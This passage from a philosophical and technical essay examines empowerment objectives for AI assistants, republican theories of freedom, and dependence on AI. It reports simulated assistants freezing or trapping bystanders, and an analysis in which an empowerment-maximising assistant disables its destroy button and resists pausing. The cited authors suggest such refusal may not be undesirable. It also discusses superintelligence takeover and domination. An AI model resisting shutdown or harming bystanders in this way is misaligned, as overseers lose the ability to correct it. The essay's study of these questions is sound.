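Their theorem concerns actions that help the user at the bystander's expense compared with the reference. Suppose each such action costs the bystander at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference does, with later actions again counting for less, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. Then the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

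$$\eta\, \delta_B > \epsilon$$

If $\eta$ is 4 and each action takes half a bit from the bystander, he loses at least 2 bits. If he gains at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, he ends up at least half a bit worse off. This is simple accounting, and it doesn't predict when an assistant will learn to act this way. The user's gain isn't part of the calculation, but it explains why the assistant would choose such actions. For example, the assistant might be able to close a doorway, which would leave the user better placed and the bystander with fewer places to go.

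To see how often this happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. Each is a grid of five squares by five with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a target square, and when one of them reaches it, a new target appears somewhere else. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each assistant in two ways. One version maximised the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and the other tried to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

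| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Harm did not rise steadily as the assistant became more capable. When the empowering assistant gained the ability to move any box, the rate of harm fell from 56 to 31 per cent. Yang and colleagues suspect that this ability gave it more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The choice of objective made no reliable difference for the two weaker assistants, but it made a very large difference for the assistant that could freeze people.

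The assistant that pursued the user's goal froze the bystander repeatedly, apparently because his movements interfered with its plans. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random and so already allowed for him getting in the way. This result favours goal-agnostic assistance, but the reason has more to do with how the researchers estimated empowerment than with respect for bystanders.

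Some of the harm came from weaker assistants. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's target and then stayed on the target for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box, but the user's target never appeared there, so it left him trapped. Steiner would deny that this omission made the bystander unfree, but the study counts it as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let him out.

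These percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants will harm bystanders. The layout generator is designed to start the user where boxes can trap them. The simulated people take the shortest path to their targets and don't learn, complain, bargain or agree to take turns. Empowerment is calculated only three steps ahead, and the estimate assumes that everyone moves at random after the first step. The percentages also don't measure how much influence the bystander lost, only how often he lost some. But the study does show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's options without a hostile aim.

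The obvious remedy is to count the bystander too. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, using 110 further layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their target. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52 per cent of those 106, the joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. However, users reached their targets less often with the joint assistant. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and note that there is no obvious right answer about whom to favour. A plain sum would also have the same problem with the slave-owner as any other total.

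### A score for a whole population

Heitzig and Potham's measure for a population is a response to that trouble. If $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$ in bits, the population's power is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi > 0$ determines how much protection the least powerful people get. Each person contributes a term to the sum that shrinks as their power grows, so a smaller sum means a better score. With $\xi = 1$, someone who can reliably attain any one of $n$ goals contributes $1/n$, so a person with only one goal within reach contributes 1 and a person with a thousand contributes $1/1000$.

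Suppose two people have 3 bits and 1 bit. With $\xi = 1$, the sum is $1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625$, and $P = -\log_2 0.625 \approx 0.68$. If they have 2 bits each instead, the sum is $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$, and $P = 1$. Both splits total 4 bits, but the equal one scores higher. The measure also favours abolition. If we treat the bits in the slavery example as individual power, the score rises from about −3.3 to about −2.6 when the owner loses his 10 bits and the ten slaves gain 1 bit each.

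The formula follows from axioms much like those for individual power, and two of them largely determine its form. The first requires the ranking of situations to stay the same when an extra delay discounts everyone's capability for every goal by the same factor. Such a discount subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power, and only exponential terms keep the ranking fixed. The second, which Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus, requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing. This rules out formulas in which one person's growing power could make up for any loss to the rest.

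They then show how strongly the measure protects a person's last bit of choice. Suppose one person and $k$ others have 1 bit each, and the first person falls to 0 bits. Her term rises from $2^{-\xi}$ to 1, so the sum grows by $1 - 2^{-\xi}$. Each of the others contributes $2^{-\xi}$, and however powerful they become, their terms can only shrink towards zero. So their gains can reduce the sum by less than $k\,2^{-\xi}$, and they can never make up for her loss if

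$$k\, 2^{-\xi} \le 1 - 2^{-\xi}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

With $\xi = 2$, this gives $k \le 3$. Her term rises by three quarters, and the other three contribute a quarter each, so even unlimited power for all three could not quite compensate.

The protection ends when a fourth person gains. Suppose four people go from two attainable goals to five, while a fifth drops from two to one and so loses all choice. The four people's terms fall from $1/4$ to $1/25$ each and hers rises from $1/4$ to 1, so the sum falls from 1.25 to 1.16 and the score improves. To protect her against the gains of a million people, $\xi$ would have to be about 20, and to protect her against the gains of everyone else alive, about 33.

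### Which theory of justice is this?

As $\xi$ gets very large, the smallest share of power dominates the score, and the ranking approaches Van Parijs's leximin rule. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the ranking approaches one based on total bits. So a developer who sets $\xi$ is choosing a position between two well-known theories of distribution. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

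Although Heitzig and Potham call it inequality aversion, the measure expresses what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. An egalitarian objects to the gap between people, so for her the importance of helping Ravi may depend on how well everyone else is doing. Heitzig and Potham's independence axiom excludes this, because under it people whose power stays the same cannot affect the ranking. Taking power from strong people merely to close a gap also never counts as an improvement under the measure. If the therapy would raise Olga from 4 bits to 5 and Ravi from 2 to 3, Ravi's gain reduces the sum four times as much when $\xi = 1$, because he has less.

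Heitzig and Potham's measure is not a theory of rights. The protection in the corollary lapses when enough other people would benefit, but a right not to be enslaved does not. The measure also ignores how people came to have their power, whereas for Steiner and Nozick, justice depends largely on whether people obtained what they have without violating anyone's rights. Under the measure, a man who has few options because a court jailed him for violence has the same claim to help as someone who has always been poor, apart from the risk he poses to other people's power.

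The axioms also assume someone has already decided who counts. Each additional person with limited power adds a term to the sum and so lowers the score. In the example with 3 bits and 1 bit, the score would rise from 0.68 to 3 if the weaker person died and the formula dropped her. If the formula kept her at 0 bits, the score would fall to −0.17. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large populations. A designer at least has to keep the dead in the sum, or the assistant could improve its score by letting the weakest people die.

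Heitzig and Potham chose several of the axioms to control a machine's incentives, because their main worry is that AI will disempower people. Focusing on disempowerment makes good sense as a safeguard against an assistant that concentrates power, but it is more open to dispute as a claim about justice, because people who are already powerful still have interests.

The anonymity axiom, under which it doesn't matter who has which share, causes the most trouble for a personal assistant. A clinic's booking system should follow the axiom. But if Olga's assistant followed it, it would give the last place to Ravi whenever he had less power, and few people would pay for such an assistant. Most of us accept that a lawyer may work for one client as long as she keeps to the rules of the court. Olga's assistant could likewise look for a place for her, provided that it joined the queue like everyone else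 and didn't reserve places she was unlikely to use.

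## Are people free if their options depend on an AI's goodwill?

Suppose Olga's assistant gets her a place in therapy, and while she recovers it reads her letters aloud, pays her bills and books her taxis. She can do far more with its help, so any measure of her options goes up. But the company that runs the assistant can change or withdraw it whenever it likes. Some philosophers think this power makes her less free even if the company never uses it.

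### The slave with a kind master

These philosophers call themselves republicans, after an old tradition of thinking about citizens and free states. The best known are the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner. They define freedom as the absence of domination, so they think a slave is unfree even if her master is kind and never interferes with her.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination, by which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices she is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to respect her interests as she sees them. So a government can tax its citizens without dominating them if they can effectively contest what it does.

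In a 2003 paper, Pettit separated option-freedom, which depends on what options a person has and how easily she can take them, from agency-freedom, which depends on her standing in relation to other people. A slave may have a lot of option-freedom but has no agency-freedom. AI researchers' measures of freedom are about options.

### Does a capability count if it is a favour?

Pettit (2001) argues in *Capability and Freedom* that Sen's approach needs the idea of non-domination. He starts from Sen's view that a person can be free without making the choice herself, as when doctors follow the known wishes of an unconscious patient. On this view, her preference must be decisive, meaning that she gets what she prefers because she prefers it.

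Pettit thinks a person is free only if her preference is decisive in a way that meets two conditions. It must be decisive whatever she prefers, as Sen also says, or a contented slave would count as free. Pettit adds that its being decisive must not depend on anyone's favour. Otherwise a servant who is always in trouble could become free by learning to flatter her master, which seems just as wrong.

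He then imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to spend his income on his poor subjects. They get food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best foreign hospitals, and they may decline any of it. Their prospects are good, but Pettit denies that they have the *capability* to be healthy or educated, because nothing binds the ruler to continue. In a second version, they can get these benefits by fawning on the ruler and his favourites. Pettit expects most people to find this repellent, and suggests that in normal circumstances we should perhaps never give up capability for better prospects.

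The second version is more persuasive than the first, but it also changes the facts. People who must flatter the ruler can no longer both speak their minds and keep the hospital. "Never" also seems too strong. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* calls the two approaches closely related but notes that a 2001 exchange between Pettit and Sen brought out potential differences. The two approaches may differ on how much a favour should count. If a neighbour drives Olga to town every week out of kindness, she can do much that she couldn't do before, and an account that recorded only her dependence on him would miss this.

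On Pettit's account, people can be free without doing everything for themselves. Cohen had accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which people flourish only through their own effort. Pettit replies that a government can serve people's preferences without any effort from them, if it fears their reaction, if activists speak for them with their acquiescence, or if lawmakers have to live under their own laws. So Olga can leave her bills to an assistant and still be free in his sense, as long as something would force the company to change course if it stopped serving her.

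### Is domination just a risk?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think negative liberty can already explain what is wrong with the kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two parts to their answer.

Part of the argument is that we should measure freedom by counting the combinations of actions open to people. Suppose a ruler's subjects can use the hospital or not, and can criticise him or keep quiet. That makes four combinations, but if critics lose access to the hospital, only three remain. People who have to flatter someone are therefore less free in the negative sense.

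The other part is that freedom depends on how likely others are to stop us in future. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the ruler will close the hospital, the chance that it stays open for ten years is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. People under arbitrary power usually face a higher risk of interference, and Carter and Kramer think this risk is what makes the power objectionable.

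Republicans reply that freedom requires interference to be impossible, not just improbable. They describe a kind husband who is very unlikely to restrict his wife, though their society would let him. She is still subject to his power, and this may affect whether employers offer her work. A defender of negative liberty can answer that if employers turn her away, she has lost options, so we don't need a new concept of freedom to explain her loss.

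Requiring that interference be impossible also causes trouble, because a stranger could always stab me in the street. Pettit and Skinner therefore require only that no one can interfere *with impunity*. But even if the police catch every attacker, some people will still get stabbed. Groups are also a problem, since enough people acting together could overpower anyone. Republicans answer that a group dominates only if its members know each other's intentions and have an obvious way to act together. Critics reply that plenty of groups meet this test.

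Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett proposed another answer in 2019. On their view, we can ignore the possibility that someone will interfere if the news that he isn't the sort of person to do so would change nothing significant. In a patriarchal society, employers might offer a woman a job if they learned that her husband was benevolent, so she is dominated. In San Francisco, the same news would change nothing, so a wife there is free.

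Jafarov and Huseynli object that a possibility we can safely ignore is just one with a low enough probability. They also describe a husband who could lock up his terminally ill and depressed wife. Everyone knows she has no wish to go out, so news of his kindness would change nobody's behaviour, but he still has unchecked power over her. According to the encyclopedia, it is unsettled whether republicans have a distinct concept of freedom or good arguments for protecting negative freedom.

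### Who can withdraw the help?

The individual power metric counts every goal Olga might have, so it meets Pettit's condition that freedom must not depend on what she happens to prefer. But it is calculated from what the assistant is *likely* to do, so the assistant's expected goodwill counts as part of her power.

Suppose Olga has eight goals that she can reach only with help. The company's assistant succeeds 99 per cent of the time, allowing for the chance that the company withdraws it. Another assistant runs on a device that she owns and nobody else can switch off, but it breaks down more often and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discount for delay:

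| | Chance of success | Individual power | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's assistant | 99% | 2.97 bits | the company, at will |
| Olga's own device | 95% | 2.85 bits | nobody but Olga |

The company's assistant scores better on the metric, and Carter and Kramer would also favour it if they trusted the figures. Republican theorists would worry about the company because it could dominate people, which a breakdown cannot do.

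If the 99 per cent figure is accurate, Olga seems to have little reason to accept five times as many failures. But it is much easier to estimate how often a device breaks than to predict what a company will do over ten years. The company's owners may change, and it has most to gain from threatening to withdraw the assistant when Olga can least manage without it. It could use the threat to raise the price or demand her data without ever withdrawing the assistant. A careful estimate of her future options would include these risks, but one based on the assistant's past reliability would not.

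Ingham and Lovett's test may be useful even if it doesn't define freedom. If Olga's daughter would stop keeping paper copies of the bank statements once she knew for certain that the company would never withdraw the assistant, then the possibility of withdrawal is already affecting how she and Olga live.

### A friendly master

Sparrow applies Pettit's view to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. He thinks that making such a system friendly to people, as many writers hope to do, would leave us in the position of well-treated pets. On this view, power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can contest and check it, and the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that people could not overthrow a machine so much cleverer than they are. If they are right, Sparrow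 argues, we would be unfree even if the system consulted us and never wanted to harm us. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument would also imply that we should not want a perfectly good God to exist, because God could interfere in our choices and we could neither control this nor remove him from power. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

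Luck's God is good by definition, so the risk of mistreatment is zero. If you don't mind being dominated by such a God, you probably worry about a powerful AI because it might turn out not to be good, as Carter and Kramer would suggest. If you do mind, you agree with Pettit. But nobody can show that the risk from a superintelligence is close to zero, so both sides have reason to want some way of checking it.

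### Would it let people switch it off?

The most obvious check on an AI is an off switch. Heitzig and Potham analyse a model in which an assistant maximises their proposed objective and one person relies on it. The assistant controls whether two buttons work, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Heitzig and Potham find that it will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

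The reason is that a working pause button gives the person something else to decide, which is worth 1 bit. But while the assistant is paused, she loses the power that its help gives her. If that help is worth $d$ bits and the assistant expects to be paused a fraction $p$ of the time, it permits pausing roughly when

$$p \times d < 1$$

Destruction would cost her those $d$ bits permanently, so the assistant prevents it unless it thinks she is very unlikely to press the button.

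The proof doesn't quite use the objective that the rest of the paper derives. For one person, that objective counts each moment with $I$ bits of power as a loss of $2^{-\xi\eta I}$, where $\xi$ is the protection for people with little power and $\eta$ does the same for moments when power is low. The proof uses $I^{-\xi\eta}$ instead. With the derived formula and both parameters set to 1, the assistant permits pausing only when

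$$p < \frac{1}{2^d - 1}$$

| Power that depends on the assistant | Most pausing it permits, by the published approximation | Most pausing it permits, by the derived objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | no limit | no limit |
| 4 bits | 25% of the time | 7% of the time |
| 10 bits | 10% of the time | 0.1% of the time |

Both formulas imply that the more someone relies on the assistant, the less readily it accepts being paused. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused, but say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the system would refuse only when doing so increases human power as they measure it.

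Someone who thinks of freedom in terms of probabilities might agree with them, because if switching off the assistant would leave Olga with almost no options, keeping it running protects her freedom. Republicans would object even when the pause button works, because the assistant could disable it at the next step. Her ability to stop the assistant would then depend on the assistant's calculations, and Pettit says that this sort of favour cannot amount to freedom.

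### Planning for failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest that developers could limit people's dependence on an AI assistant by making it assume that at each step there is some chance it will stop working, temporarily or for good. The assistant would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

Suppose the assistant can either do Olga's paperwork or teach her to do most of it herself. With invented numbers, doing the paperwork gives her 5 bits of power when the assistant is available and 1 bit when it isn't. Teaching gives her 4 bits and 3 bits. If the assistant assumes it will always be available, it does the paperwork. If it maximises her average power, it teaches her when it expects to be unavailable more than a third of the time. The derived objective gives more weight to her worst moments, so under it the assistant switches to teaching when it expects to be unavailable about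 8 per cent of the time.

The objective's aversion to low power makes the assistant resist being paused when Olga depends on it, but also gives the assistant a stronger reason to prepare her for its absence. Teaching her reduces the power that depends on the assistant from 4 bits to 1, and the assistant would then let her pause it as often as she liked.

They also suggest making the assistant assume that it may become corrupted and start working to *minimise* people's power. This addresses a different danger. If the assistant held the only password to Olga's bank account, a breakdown would lock her out, but a hostile assistant could also spend her money. An assistant that planned for its own corruption would have a reason not to acquire such control, which comes close to what republicans want. But it would still weigh the danger by its probability, so if developers set that probability very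 low, it might accept the password for convenience.

### Losing the ability to do without it

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination from incapacitation, in which people lose the power to build flourishing lives. If people stop practising what an assistant does for them, the assistant can contribute to incapacitation without anyone intending harm.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people could lose their moral skills, which they develop by making difficult decisions themselves. Avigail Ferdman's *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025) attributes deskilling to the arrangements people live and work under. If so, telling individuals to use AI less will not be enough. A clerk whose office gives her only enough time to approve letters written by an AI assistant cannot keep up her own writing skills by willpower alone.

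In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students practising maths in Turkey. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and the students who used it did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

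Some evidence suggests that experts can also lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 patients, not a randomised trial, so another change at the same time may explain the fall. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence about cause and effect, but it concerns students who failed to learn a skill, not people who lost one.

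The individual power metric would miss both kinds of loss if the assistant expected to always be available, because a doctor with AI can still find adenomas. Lost skill affects the score only when the model includes times without help. Lost skill also raises $d$, since people can do less on their own, and this makes the assistant less likely to accept a pause.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an assistant can reduce people's agency even if it does exactly what they ask and doesn't seek power for itself, because repeated advice can narrow the choices people consider and change what they intend. They want developers to make preserving human agency a separate goal, but they also argue that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly judge whether agency is being preserved. Republican theorists of freedom would ask who could overrule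 those systems.

### What would make reliance safe?

Both views support the same kinds of safeguard, but for different reasons and to different degrees.

| Safeguard | If domination is only a risk | If domination is a loss of freedom in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: Olga can move to another assistant | worthwhile if it makes losing help less likely | necessary, but not enough if every provider can withdraw help at will |
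| Contestability: she can challenge a decision and have it reversed | worthwhile if it prevents bad decisions | essential, even if decisions are usually good |
| Retained ability: she can manage without an assistant | worth its cost if failure is likely enough | important because it weakens the provider's power over her |

Being able to switch assistants can be very effective against ordinary failures. If two assistants each fail 5 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together only 0.25 per cent of the time. But if they run on the same company's model, one decision could stop both. Olga also needs to be able to take her records with her, and to have an alternative that doesn't impose the same terms.

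For Pettit, decisions are contestable only if someone outside the company, such as a court or regulator, can make it reverse them, so a complaints form that the company can ignore would not be enough. This may reduce reliability a little, for example if the company has to delay an update while a challenge is heard. Someone concerned only with probabilities would have to weigh that delay against the errors it prevents, while a republican would probably accept the delay even if the company rarely made mistakes.

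Retained ability imposes the greatest burden, since Olga got an assistant so that she wouldn't have to do everything herself. Requiring her to pay her own bills every month to stay in practice would be close to the athletic ideal that Pettit rejects. Her daughter could keep up the skill instead, or a local office could employ people who have it. Hospitals could likewise have some doctors regularly examine patients without AI, though patients who got less accurate examinations as a result could fairly complain.
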